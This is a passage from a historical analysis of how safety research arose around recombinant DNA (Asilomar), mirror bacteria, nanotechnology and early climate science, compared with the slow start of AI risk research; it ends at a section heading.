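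### From a telephone call to federal rules

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had joined bacterial DNA to DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. He planned to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When his student Janet Mertz described the plan on a course, one of the teachers, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to say how dangerous he thought it was. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted others, including members of the Hastings Center, and then dropped the experiment. In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) pieced the story together from interviews and the participants' own writings. She was working for MIRI, which wanted to know what the episode implied for AI.

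At first the technique was so difficult that few laboratories could have followed Berg. Then, at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described a much easier method that could combine DNA from any two organisms. Berg later said that making such molecules could now "literally be a high school science experiment". Attendees discussed the hazards that evening. The next morning they voted overwhelmingly to write to the president of the National Academy of Sciences, and by a smaller majority to publish the letter.

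The academy asked Berg to chair a committee, which published its own letter in *Science* on 26 July 1974. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already carry;
- joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside cells, such as plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another.

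The committee also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to appoint an advisory committee. The new committee would oversee experiments on the hazards, find ways to stop the molecules spreading, and write guidelines. An international meeting was to follow early in 1975. Berg and his colleagues admitted they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

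Unlike Good's appeal four years earlier, the Berg letter listed tasks for a specific official and proposed a time for the scientists to meet. Its eleven signatories included Boyer and his collaborator Stanley Cohen, who were giving up some of their most promising experiments. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

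The international meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Time's *Doomsday* puts the number of scientists at 134, Blue and Hogan's *Getting democracy wrong* (2024) at 140, and the National Library of Medicine at 150. Some lawyers and journalists also attended. The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* records that NIH and the National Science Foundation paid for the meeting.

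The organisers expected so much disagreement that they planned to issue their recommendations without a vote. But on the last evening Roger Dworkin, a law professor who had asked Berg for a place on the programme, explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research made anyone ill. Grace reports that the talk scared attendees into wanting some recommendations. The next day they insisted on a vote and overwhelmingly backed the organisers' proposals. Cohen and James Watson voted against them. Watson had signed the Berg letter but then changed his mind.

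The conference proposed to end the moratorium and match the precautions to the risk, with four levels of safety and a small class of experiments that nobody should do yet. NIH had already set up its advisory committee, and in June 1976 NIH issued guidelines. The required laboratory precautions ranged from P1, ordinary careful bench work, to P4, a sealed laboratory with airlocks. For riskier experiments, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that were supposed to die if they escaped. The rules banned a few experiments, such as cloning the genes for the most potent toxins.

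### Why the biologists could act so quickly

The delay between the first public warning and dedicated funding was between one and five years for recombinant DNA, compared with at least 49 years for AI. The one-year figure counts up to the NIH committee of 1974, and the five-year figure counts up to the large risk experiments that followed.

The scientists who gave the warning were about to do the experiments themselves, which helped a great deal. They knew which steps worried them and could remove the danger temporarily by stopping. Wiener and Good could not do this because neither was building the machine he warned about. Nobody could accuse Berg of attacking a rival's work either, because his warnings had started with his own.

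However, scientists are not very good judges of their own experiments. Berg, Watson and the biochemist Maxine Singer all noticed that people thought their own work was safe while agreeing that other people's might not be. Pollack said he would probably have explained away his concerns if they had affected his own research. Top scientists also became much more worried once less skilled ones could use the technique, which may have been good sense or the same bias.

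NIH paid for most of the research, so it could make the guidelines a condition of its grants. Companies were free to ignore them, but David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace that everyone in industry obeyed every recommendation. A dominant funder can't be the whole explanation, because the moratorium held without any funding rule, and AI had a dominant funder too, ARPA. ARPA could have attached conditions to its grants in 1975, but it would have struggled to name an experiment that McCarthy or Minsky ought to stop. Unlike NIH, it also wasn't responsible for public health.

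The biologists also feared that outsiders would regulate them. Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily banned some of the work, then created a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. Congress considered legislation. Berg thought interest in a ban faded once people saw that the research might make money.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six similar cases, including physicists' attempt to keep nuclear research secret in 1939. Scientists seemed more likely to govern themselves when their field was small, the risk was obvious, the government might intervene, and journals and eminent scientists supported the effort. Recombinant DNA met all of these conditions. AI in 1972 was a small field with eminent scientists, but the risk was far from obvious and no government was threatening to intervene. This evidence is weak because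 people did act in all six cases.

The danger was also immediate. Baltimore told Grace that the people at Asilomar spent little time on anything that would not arise for five years or more, because they were busy with what was already possible. Grace looked for signs that anyone had prepared for the problem years ahead and found none. The easier method had surprised everyone. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can respond quickly to a hazard in experiments they are about to run, but almost no evidence that they will prepare for one fifty years away.

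### Testing the danger on mice

Many of the fears about recombinant DNA were speculative, but biologists could test some of them with animals and techniques they already had. The first question was whether the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, could live in people. In 1975 two British bacteriologists published an experiment in which volunteers swallowed it. The bacteria disappeared within days and seldom passed their plasmids to other bacteria.

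The most important experiment tested whether gut bacteria could carry a tumour virus into the body, the fear that had stopped Berg. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH chose polyoma, which causes tumours in rodents, because a minute dose infects a mouse and the mouse then makes antibodies that are easy to detect. If bacteria could deliver a working virus, the experimenters were most likely to notice it with polyoma.

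The experiment went roughly as follows:

1. Rowe and Martin's team inserted the complete DNA of the virus into a plasmid and put the plasmid into a weakened strain of K-12.
2. They fed the living bacteria to some mice and injected them into others.
3. They tested the mice for antibodies to polyoma.
4. As a check, they cut the viral DNA back out of the plasmid and injected it by itself.

The bacteria did not infect the mice, but the viral DNA that the team had cut out did. This showed that the DNA still worked and that the mice had stayed healthy because the bacteria failed to deliver it. In other tests, the team used a virus that infects bacteria as the carrier. When it carried two copies of the polyoma DNA joined end to end, it could infect mice when injected, though much less efficiently than polyoma itself.

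An experiment that finds no infections can only put an upper limit on the infection rate. If none of 100 mice became infected, for example, one could be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate was below about 3 per cent, because a 3 per cent rate would still produce no infections in 100 mice about one time in twenty. Each mouse in the experiment received a huge number of bacteria, so the chance of infection from any single bacterium must be far smaller. A more serious limit is that the experiment tested only one virus in a weakened host, so it could not show what would happen with a toxin gene, or if the DNA moved into a hardier strain. Some biologists also thought that the infections from the double copies deserved more attention than they got.

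The tests were slow, partly because the guidelines required the team to use a P4 laboratory. NIH announced its first major relaxation of the rules in December 1978, before the main results appeared in *Science* in March 1979. In 1980 it reduced the precautions for most experiments with K-12 to the lowest level.

Susan Wright, a historian of science who became one of the main critics of the process, argued that leading biologists had decided by 1977, before the decisive experiments, that the hazards were exaggerated, and that their wish to avoid legislation strongly influenced them. That June, infectious disease specialists meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, had concluded that nobody was likely to turn E. coli K-12 into an epidemic germ by accident. According to Wright, the participants agreed less about smaller hazards, such as harm to laboratory workers, than the public summaries suggested.

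She seems to be right about the order, though officials may have heard early results before publication. But the later evidence mostly supported relaxing the rules. Berg points out that researchers made a huge number of recombinants over several years and nothing serious happened. After Asilomar, biologists also learned that bacteria and other cells take up foreign DNA in nature all the time. The weakened bacteria, however, turned out to be hardier than their designers had believed, which counted against relaxing the rules.

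### More rules than research

Biosafety, the work of protecting people from the organisms in laboratories, became a profession. The occupation existed before Asilomar, and safety staff from the US Army's biological laboratories had been holding meetings since the 1950s, but the conference led to many more employers for them. The guidelines required universities to set up committees to review experiments, and the committees needed people who knew about filters, cabinets and waste. American biosafety officers founded their own association in 1984. Berg and the geneticist George Church both regard better laboratory safety as one of the conference's most important results. Before it, chemists and physicists had been moving into the subject, and the way they handled organisms shocked experienced microbiologists.

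Dedicated research on the risks of recombinant DNA stayed small. A few teams did the main experiments, and most of them had other research to return to. As reassuring results came in, there was less reason to pay for more experiments, which is a problem for any field that studies a danger. The NIH committee survived by moving to other questions, mainly gene therapy.

By the definition used for AI, recombinant DNA produced a lasting system of rules and a safety profession, but only a brief burst of research into the danger itself. That was probably enough, because the hazards Asilomar addressed seem to have been close to non-existent. Grace found that scientists still disagree about whether their colleagues should have known this in 1975. If the organisms had been deadly, the precautions would have helped somewhat, though Grace doubts that they would have contained a catastrophic one for long.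 If better procedures halved a rate of one escape a month, they would meaningfully reduce stomach upsets, but they would delay the escape of a germ that could end civilisation by only about a month.

### What Asilomar left out

Baltimore opened the conference by excluding two subjects, biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, objected that this left only the hazards of "experiments that scientists were particularly interested in doing". The conference did not address commercial uses or deliberate misuse. Wright argued that by treating the matter as a laboratory hazard, biologists turned it into a technical problem that they were the obvious people to solve, and that the public had little say in what the technology was for. Blue and Hogan trace the same complaint through fifty years of later meetings modelled on Asilomar,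 including one on AI in 2017.

Scientists on the other side also disliked the conference. Boyer called it a nightmare. Cohen compared it to a witch hunt and said people with contrary opinions were afraid to express them.

Berg defends the meeting's narrow scope by arguing that the participants had no control over germ warfare, and that it was better to deal with the immediate problem than with every ethical question genetic medicine might one day raise. He and Baltimore told Grace that the meeting succeeded because it kept to scientific issues. A later attempt to use the same approach for stem cell research failed, which they attribute to the disagreement being about values.

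The defenders are probably right that a wider agenda would have prevented agreement in four days. Michie's meeting at Lake Como had a much wider agenda, and nobody left with anything to do. But the critics were right that the excluded subjects mattered. One of the Asilomar working groups warned of military uses and recommended a treaty to ban them. In those same years the Soviet Union was secretly building a large biological weapons programme, which later used genetic engineering to make germs resistant to antibiotics. Baltimore thinks natural germs are still the more promising weapons, and that worry about engineered ones may have distracted people from the natural ones.

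In 2000, many of the original organisers returned to Asilomar with historians, ethicists and lawyers. According to Blue and Hogan, the group agreed that the old model no longer suited biotechnology. Too many scientists now had commercial interests, and the dispute over genetically modified food had shown that the public cared about more than containment.

### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, biologists warned about mirror bacteria. Their warning is a test of whether experts can organise against a danger that is still years away. Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but living things use almost entirely left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make many of the reversed molecules, some of which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of reversed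 molecules. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not produce one, because it would have to reverse every molecule at once.

The 38 scientists who signed the warning in *Science* worked in nine countries. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) sets out their reasoning. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, as do the viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in check. Most antibiotics also depend on molecular shape. A mirror bacterium might evade all these defences and infect people, animals and plants.

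BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* explains that *E. coli* can live on some compounds with no handedness, and that other bacteria need only simple chemicals such as carbon dioxide. This weakens the objection that a mirror bacterium would starve because most of the food around it would have the wrong handedness.

The signatories concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that the technology could be ready in 10 to 30 years, and that some of the group had spent years working towards it. As in 1974, the people giving the warning were giving something up, but they lost much less than Berg's generation did, because chemists can make mirror molecules, which are useful and do not seem very dangerous, without mirror bacteria. With advanced AI, by contrast, Good expected the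 most useful machine to also be the most dangerous.

In the next two years, the signatories started holding meetings through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, several American funders said they would not pay for attempts to create mirror life, and the signatories believe that nobody is now trying. The fund and an NIH grant supported a workshop that drew more than 125 people in October 2025, according to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025). The fund also asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop, whose proceedings came out in 2026. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for a global forum to agree on red lines. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, began offering grants for research on how immune systems respond to mirror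 molecules and which antibiotics would still work.

The response to the 2024 warning about mirror life shows that experts can organise money, meetings and some research at least a decade before a danger exists, without an accident to prompt them. BBC Science Focus dates the first warning to 1992, but scientists discussed the risk only informally for the next three decades. According to WHO, this was because nobody assessed it thoroughly until building mirror life began to look possible. The gap between 1992 and 2024 looks rather like the early history of AI. The 2024 group published a long technical report with its warning and, much as Berg's committee had, said which research it wanted.

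Research on the risks of mirror bacteria is harder than it was for recombinant DNA. Rowe and Martin could put the feared combination into a mouse, but nobody can safely do the equivalent with a mirror bacterium. Even partial studies could help someone build one, a problem the Centre for Long-Term Resilience calls an "evidence dilemma" in a report summarised by Longterm Wiki. Researchers can test single molecules and drugs, then debate what the results imply for a whole organism.

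Scientists already disagree about the risks of mirror life. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also thinks chemists could fairly easily make mirror versions of existing antibiotics. The WHO responds to the point about drugs that doctors might treat people, but nobody could treat every wild plant and animal. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist in China who makes mirror molecules, thinks creating mirror organisms is far beyond present science. He is among those who call a broad moratorium on early research premature in *MIT Technology Review*'s *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*.

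Scientists disagree about where mirror-life research should stop. Many would not build a mirror ribosome, the structure that assembles a cell's proteins, because every living cell needs ribosomes. Others want to build one because it could make mirror drugs cheaply. A contributor to *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, in Issues in Science and Technology, wants research to stop so far short of a living organism that no terrorist could finish the work, even if that means giving up some useful science. At a panel in Geneva, Gérard Escher preferred a few narrow red lines, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026).

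Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, recommend starting on laws and treaties now because they take so long. Until those exist, restraint on creating mirror life is voluntary, as it was for recombinant DNA in 1974. Berg's moratorium had to last about seven months before scientists met to replace it with rules, but the restraint on mirror life may have to last for decades, and biologists who want a mirror ribosome have not agreed to it.

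## Why did nanotechnology get a safety field, though not for the danger first warned of?

Like mirror bacteria, the machines that Eric Drexler described in 1986 could have spread by copying themselves, and nobody had made one. Drexler, an engineer then attached to MIT's AI laboratory, expected people to build "assemblers", devices smaller than a cell that would make almost anything by putting molecules together one at a time. He called this nanotechnology. Most scientists now use the word for making materials and devices with parts about 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across, such as the mineral particles in clear sunscreen. For about two decades, the US government has funded research into whether such particles are toxic, while the few people who study self-copying machines have depended on private donors.

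### Drexler's replicators

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined an assembler that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. If every copy does the same, ten hours allows 36 doublings, producing 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, assemblers. Drexler calculated that they would weigh a ton within a day and more than the Earth within two, unless they ran out of raw materials first. This became known as the "grey goo" problem. As with Good's intelligence explosion, the multiplication is right, but it doesn't show that anyone can build the first machine, or that the machine could find enough energy and material outdoors.

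*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) quotes Drexler's warning, in a book chapter called "Engines of Destruction", that self-copying machines and thinking machines "pose basic threats to people and to life on Earth". Drexler was therefore also warning about advanced AI, though his later quarrel with Smalley was about assemblers.

Drexler thought that somebody would build assemblers sooner or later, so he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to help society prepare. In 1999 the institute held a workshop that drafted safety guidelines, under which no replicator should be able to copy itself in the natural environment. Designers could, for example, make a replicator depend on an artificial fuel, much as biologists had tried to weaken bacteria so that they would die outside the laboratory.

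Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, warned many more people of the danger in April 2000 with an essay in *Wired*, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and intelligent robots because all three might copy themselves, and because a small group could use them without the rare materials a nuclear weapon needs. Joy wanted scientists to give up some of the research, whereas Foresight wanted them to do it carefully. Two years later Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a thriller about a swarm of tiny machines that escapes from its makers.

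### The argument with Smalley

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, had shared a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. He credited Drexler's book, which he read in 1991, with drawing him into nanotechnology. But he was also a leading campaigner for a national research programme, and he thought talk of self-copying machines, which he called a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream", might reduce public support for the programme.

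*Chemical & Engineering News*, a magazine for chemists, printed an exchange of letters between the two men on 1 December 2003. The argument went roughly like this:

1. Smalley had written in 2001 that an assembler would need tiny fingers to control every atom near the one it was placing. The fingers would be too fat to fit, and the atoms would stick to them.
2. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. An assembler would hold whole molecules, whose own bonds would keep their atoms in place. Enzymes and ribosomes build things in cells without any fingers.
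3. Smalley answered that enzymes need water, and that living things cannot make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon.
4. Drexler said that his factories would contain no enzymes. Computers, conveyors and positioning devices would bring dry molecules together in the right alignment, which would prevent most unwanted reactions.
5. Smalley objected that molecules pushed together by a robot arm would usually react in the wrong way, just as nobody can make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He expected the list of reactions that worked to be very short.

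Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since his designs did not use them. Smalley's last objection was harder to answer, because only experiments could show how long the list was, and Drexler mostly had calculations. A few experimenters had begun that work. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of the federal nanotechnology programme, mentions a group that used the tip of a scanning microscope to carry out every step of a simple chemical reaction. Such work was slow, very difficult and far from factory production.

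The two men also disagreed about who was harming nanotechnology. Smalley had read essays by Houston schoolchildren, nearly half of whom assumed that self-copying "nanobots" were possible. He told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." Drexler thought false reassurance would eventually produce a backlash.

By this time Drexler no longer proposed any machine that could turn into grey goo. His factories were fixed installations without roaming nanobots, and the danger he emphasised was deliberate abuse. He wanted the United States and its allies to do the research quickly, and said that failing to do so would be "equivalent to unilateral disarmament". Good and Moravec had likewise warned about intelligent machines while urging people to build them.

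### Did Drexler's supporters bring it on themselves?

Smalley's last letter is a clear example of boundary work. He wrote that Drexler lived in "a pretend world" and asked other chemists to join him in telling children that the monster did not exist. The chemists had a practical reason to distance themselves from Drexler. Federal spending on nanotechnology grew from an estimated $464 million in 2001 to $1.2 billion in 2005, and most of them did not want the public to associate their grants with grey goo.

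Muehlhauser suspects that the early advocates of molecular nanotechnology made this hostility worse. They wrote for the general public before doing much technical work, and the publicity irritated chemists who felt their own research deserved it more. Some chemists also believed, wrongly, that the publicity had brought the advocates a lot of money. The advocates also dismissed mainstream chemistry, although they needed to recruit chemists most of all. Muehlhauser saw the same pattern in cryonics, but stresses that he is very uncertain whether it slowed either field.

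The dates only partly support him. Drexler's popular book came out in 1986 and his main technical one, *Nanosystems*, in 1992, but he had published a paper on the idea in a leading scientific journal in 1981. As for disparagement, *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, a chapter of a popular book on Foresight's website, said chemists' efforts "could produce more impressive results" if a fraction of them were directed elsewhere. This might annoy a chemist, but it is mild compared with what Smalley wrote.

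The rival explanation is that scientists doubted the technology would work, and Muehlhauser accepts that this may be the whole reason. It also explains why people who had no dispute with Drexler behaved as they did. The National Research Council's reviewers were polite about his work and compared it to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space rockets, published decades before any rocket could reach space. They accepted that his arguments used established science, but they found his ideas hard to evaluate without experiments and thought nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient the factories he proposed would be. They wanted to fund researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

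So a cautious official could have declined to fund Drexler without being prejudiced against him. Bad relations may still have mattered, because the experiments that would have settled the question needed skilled chemists, and after 2003 young chemists had good reason to avoid the subject.

Doubts that assemblers were possible also discouraged research on their dangers, since an impossible technology would pose no danger. When Open Philanthropy (2014) looked into nanotechnology as a global catastrophic risk, it still had to ask an MIT scientist how plausible molecular manufacturing was.

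### How Congress divided the subject

President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000. It coordinates research at many federal agencies, and it had no law of its own until Congress passed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003). President Bush signed the act two days after the magazine printed the letters. It authorised about $3.7 billion over four years for five agencies.

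An earlier plan for the law included a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. In the final version, the study covered "molecular self-assembly" instead, a different process in which molecules in a fluid bump into one another and stick where they fit, without any machine to position them. Mark Modzelewski of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, explained the change by saying that scientists and Congress had no interest in "playing with Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions", according to the Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*. A writer in The New Atlantis disagreed, arguing that politicians who talked about the industrial promise of nanotechnology had Drexler's vision in mind, not products like stain-free trousers. Both could be right if Drexler's promises helped to win the money and chemists then decided how to spend it.

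Drexler's supporters did not lose completely. The reviewers quickly concluded that self-assembly was feasible, since manufacturers already used it, and then chose to consider the larger question as well. They pointed out that self-assembly cannot correct mistakes, so it cannot make very complex things. As a hypothetical example, if each part has a one in a million chance of going in wrongly, an object with a thousand parts will be perfect 99.9 per cent of the time, but one with ten million parts almost never will be. Building such an object would require something more like a factory.

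Congress also ordered a one-time study of whether responsible development needed standards or guidelines. The topics it listed included self-replicating machines and their release into nature. It also told the programme to consider the ethical and social concerns raised by using nanotechnology to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, the inventor had told Congress to expect computers more powerful than the brain, but there is no evidence that his testimony led to the clause.

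In 2003, US law named advanced AI as a topic for publicly funded research on ethics and society. The law does not seem to have led to any research on how to control such AI.

### Testing the particles

Small particles can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance, partly because they have much more surface for the same amount of material. A cube one centimetre across has a surface of 6 square centimetres, but if it is cut into cubes 10 nanometres across, their total surface is 600 square metres, more than two tennis courts. Chemical reactions happen at surfaces, so a substance that is harmless in a lump might damage cells as a powder. Very small particles can also travel deep into the lungs.

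Toxicologists could start testing nanomaterials immediately, because they had animals, standard tests and decades of experience with dust and asbestos. In 2004 Eva Oberdörster kept young largemouth bass for two days in water containing fullerenes, the molecules Smalley had won a Nobel Prize for discovering, and found signs of damage in their brains. Other researchers later traced much of the apparent toxicity to a solvent used to mix fullerenes into water. In 2008 a group led by researchers in Edinburgh injected carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice. Long, straight tubes caused inflammation like that from asbestos, but short or tangled ones did not, which gave manufacturers a reason to prefer short tubes. Because the injection bypassed the lungs, the experiment could not show how much a worker would have to inhale to be harmed, but that was an obvious question for other toxicologists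 to test next.

Papers like these could soon appear in two new journals, *Particle and Fibre Toxicology* (founded in 2004) and *Nanotoxicology* (founded in 2007). The subject grew easily because its researchers already had jobs in toxicology departments and no one doubted that the particles existed.

In July 2004, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering separated the two dangers in much the same way. Their joint report recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new chemicals, and that people avoid releasing them into the environment as far as possible until more was known. The two academies left grey goo to an annexe and thought self-replicating machines too remote for regulators to worry about.

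### Why promoters paid to look for hazards

The government wanted a nanotechnology industry, but the officials and scientists behind its programme had reason to fund research into the risks. They had just watched the public reject genetically modified food. European supermarkets had taken it off their shelves in the late 1990s, and the European Union approved no new modified crops for about six years, although there was little evidence that the food had harmed anyone. Vicki Colvin, who ran a federally funded centre at Rice on the environmental effects of nanotechnology, told Congress in 2003 that the genetically modified food industry had gone from "wow" to "yuck". She blamed the industry for not giving people enough information about safety.

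On this view, safety research is a kind of insurance. Spending 3 per cent of a programme's budget on studying hazards is worthwhile even for a promoter if it lowers the chance of losing the whole investment by more than three percentage points. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* lists safety concerns and public acceptance among the possible barriers to commercialisation, alongside patents and a shortage of patient investors. Some of the agencies involved also had a legal duty to protect workers and consumers, so insurance was not the only motive.

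The officials also had a model in the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all human DNA. In 1988 James Watson, its first American director, promised to set aside a few per cent of the budget for ethical, legal and social questions. By 2003 the project had spent $125 million on this work, according to Bioethics Today's *Nanoethics*. The bioethicist Art Caplan called it the "full employment act for bioethics", because it led universities to hire dozens of philosophers, lawyers and social scientists. The money enlarged a field that already existed.

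The same article puts nanotechnology's ethics spending at $42.6 million in one year, but adds that much of this was said to be for education. The National Science and Technology Council, which oversees the nanotechnology programme, confirms that the $43 million in its 2006 request covered education as well as ethics and society.

Langdon Winner, who studied technology and politics at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, advised Congress in 2003 not to pass a "Nanoethicist Full Employment Act". He thought scholars paid to study the ethics of a new technology drift towards "comfortable, even trivial questions", and that bioethicists rarely say no. A group at the University of South Carolina, for example, received $2.8 million to study nanotechnology and society while working inside the university's nanotechnology centre. The Bioethics Today article asked how long the group would keep its funding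 if it decided the centre's work was horrific.

Toxicologists were less free to choose comfortable answers, because another laboratory could repeat their tests. But Winner's objection applies to the questions their funders chose. Research meant to protect an investment will naturally focus on products about to go on sale.

### How much went on safety

The National Science and Technology Council's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, a supplement to the 2007 budget, counted research as safety research only if its main purpose was to understand risks to health and the environment. Later budgets use a broader category, "responsible development", which includes ethical and social questions. The later figures come from the Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026).

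| Year | What the figure covers | Amount | Share of initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Safety research only | $34.8 million | 2.9% |
| 2024 | Responsible development | $53.9 million | 2.4% |
| 2025 (estimate) | Responsible development | $49.1 million | 2.3% |
| 2026 (request) | Responsible development | $15.5 million | 1.1% |

Because the later category is broader, safety research must have taken a smaller share in 2024 than in 2005. The 2005 definition was also strict and left out, for instance, basic studies of how particles interact with living cells, even though toxicologists could use them. Some campaigners thought the spending was inadequate, and at least one group called for a moratorium on new products containing manufactured nanoparticles.

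Three per cent was still enough to support a field. Adjusted for inflation, the 2005 safety budget was several times what bioethics received in a good year of the 1970s.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Nanotechnology allows an unusually direct comparison because Congress considered both dangers in the same law. The law provided for continuing work on the hazards of ordinary nanotechnology and ordered a single study that covered self-replicating machines. Nanoparticles probably got the money because they were already in products, toxicologists could test them, and existing agencies were responsible for the workers and consumers who might be exposed. A lack of money cannot explain the difference, and neither can officials' ignorance of the more distant danger.

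AI in the 1970s had none of these advantages. ARPA sold nothing to consumers, so it had no reason to fund safety research to guard against a consumer backlash.

There is little sign that research on nanoparticle toxicity took money away from the study of Drexler's assemblers. Toxicologists could not have done much about assemblers, and Drexler's supporters were not asking for animal studies. But the toxicity funding let officials say truthfully that they were paying for safety research, which may have made it easier to ignore anyone who asked about assemblers.

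However, AI researchers had weaker grounds than chemists for dismissing the distant danger. Smalley, a Nobel laureate, had argued in detail that assemblers could not exist, whereas most of the specialists in the 1972 poll expected computers to reach human intelligence eventually. Nature offered a working example in both cases, since cells contain molecular machines and brains are intelligent. Smalley could reply that cells work in water and make nothing like steel, but it is harder to find a task that brains perform and that a machine could not in principle learn.

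Established scientists treated the two warnings much the same, so their neglect was poor evidence about whether either danger was real. Forty years after Drexler's book, nobody has built an assembler, so ignoring that danger has probably done very little harm so far.

### After the grants ended

In 2005 the National Science Foundation chose Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara, to host its two main centres on nanotechnology in society. The Arizona centre placed social scientists in laboratories to ask researchers about the choices they were making, and in 2008 it helped run citizens' panels on using technology to enhance people. The Santa Barbara centre studied public attitudes and the history of the industry. One of its historians, Patrick McCray, wrote *The Visioneers*, a book about Drexler and the advocates of space colonies, so federal money did support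 work on the assemblers, though that work was historical.

The foundation supported the two centres for about ten years, and neither continued in its original form afterwards. By then, many of the researchers had widened their subject to "responsible innovation" in any new technology. The *Journal of Responsible Innovation* began in 2014 under the Arizona centre's director, David Guston, and his university opened a school for the study of innovation and society the next year. The researchers continued to use the same methods, but few still worked mainly on nanotechnology.

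The toxicologists had less need to move, since regulators still wanted to know which particles were dangerous. In 2024 the federal agencies extended their safety strategy beyond manufactured particles to the tiny fragments that break off plastics. But even this work depends on federal budgets. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which studies what workers breathe in, spent $10.5 million on nanotechnology in 2024, and the president's budget request for 2026 included no money for that work.

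## How did warnings about carbon dioxide become climate science?

Climate research was slow to start too. In 1938 Guy Callendar, an English steam engineer, calculated that people were warming the world by burning coal and oil. The US government opened an office for research on carbon dioxide in about 1977, and very large budgets came only after 1988. The delay before the office opened was 39 years counting from Callendar, who did not think the warming was dangerous, or about 20 years counting from 1957, when the oceanographer Roger Revelle was warning Congress of severe climate shocks within a century. The delay for AI was at least 49 years. During the climate delay, however, scientists with other jobs and sponsors worked out much of what the field would later need.

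### Callendar's hobby

Sunlight warms the ground, which gives off infrared radiation, and carbon dioxide absorbs some of that radiation before it reaches space. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius had estimated in 1896 how much warmer the world would be with more of the gas. Callendar updated this work in his spare time. He thought people had added about 150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to the air in fifty years, and that three-quarters of it was still there. He calculated that the added gas was warming the world by 0.003°C a year, while records from about 200 weather stations showed a rise of 0.005°C a year. He expected the warming to help farmers in the north and keep the glaciers from returning.

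Most meteorologists did not believe him. They thought the sea would absorb nearly all the extra gas, and that water vapour already blocked the infrared that carbon dioxide would block. Nobody had the job of finding out whether they were right. The American Institute of Physics' *Government* (2026), an essay by the historian Spencer Weart, notes that hardly any institution before 1950 funded research specifically on climate change.

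The US military ended up paying for answers to both objections. It wanted to know how infrared travels through air, partly because it was building heat-seeking missiles. The physicist Gilbert Plass, who had read about the old carbon dioxide theory, worked alongside a Navy-funded group that was measuring this. He found that carbon dioxide absorbs infrared that water vapour lets through, especially in the thin, dry air high up, from which heat escapes to space. He wrote up his results in the evenings because by then he was doing weapons research at Lockheed.

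Revelle and the chemist Hans Suess dealt with the sea in 1957. Their argument went roughly like this:

1. Coal and oil contain no carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, because it decayed long ago. Burning them therefore dilutes the carbon-14 in the air.
2. Suess had found little dilution in tree rings. This implied that a molecule of carbon dioxide spends only about ten years in the air before the sea takes it up, as the sceptics would have expected.
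3. But the chemistry of seawater resists the change. If carbon dioxide in the air rises by 10 per cent, the surface water will hold only about 1 per cent more carbon, and the sea returns much of what it takes up.

Revelle and Suess still expected only a small increase unless fuel use continued to grow exponentially, which it did for some time. They wrote that people were carrying out "a large scale geophysical experiment". The Navy supported Revelle's research because it wanted to know about the oceans, including what would happen to radioactive waste in deep water. According to Weart, it had never thought to ask about carbon dioxide.

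### Working on climate without a climate job

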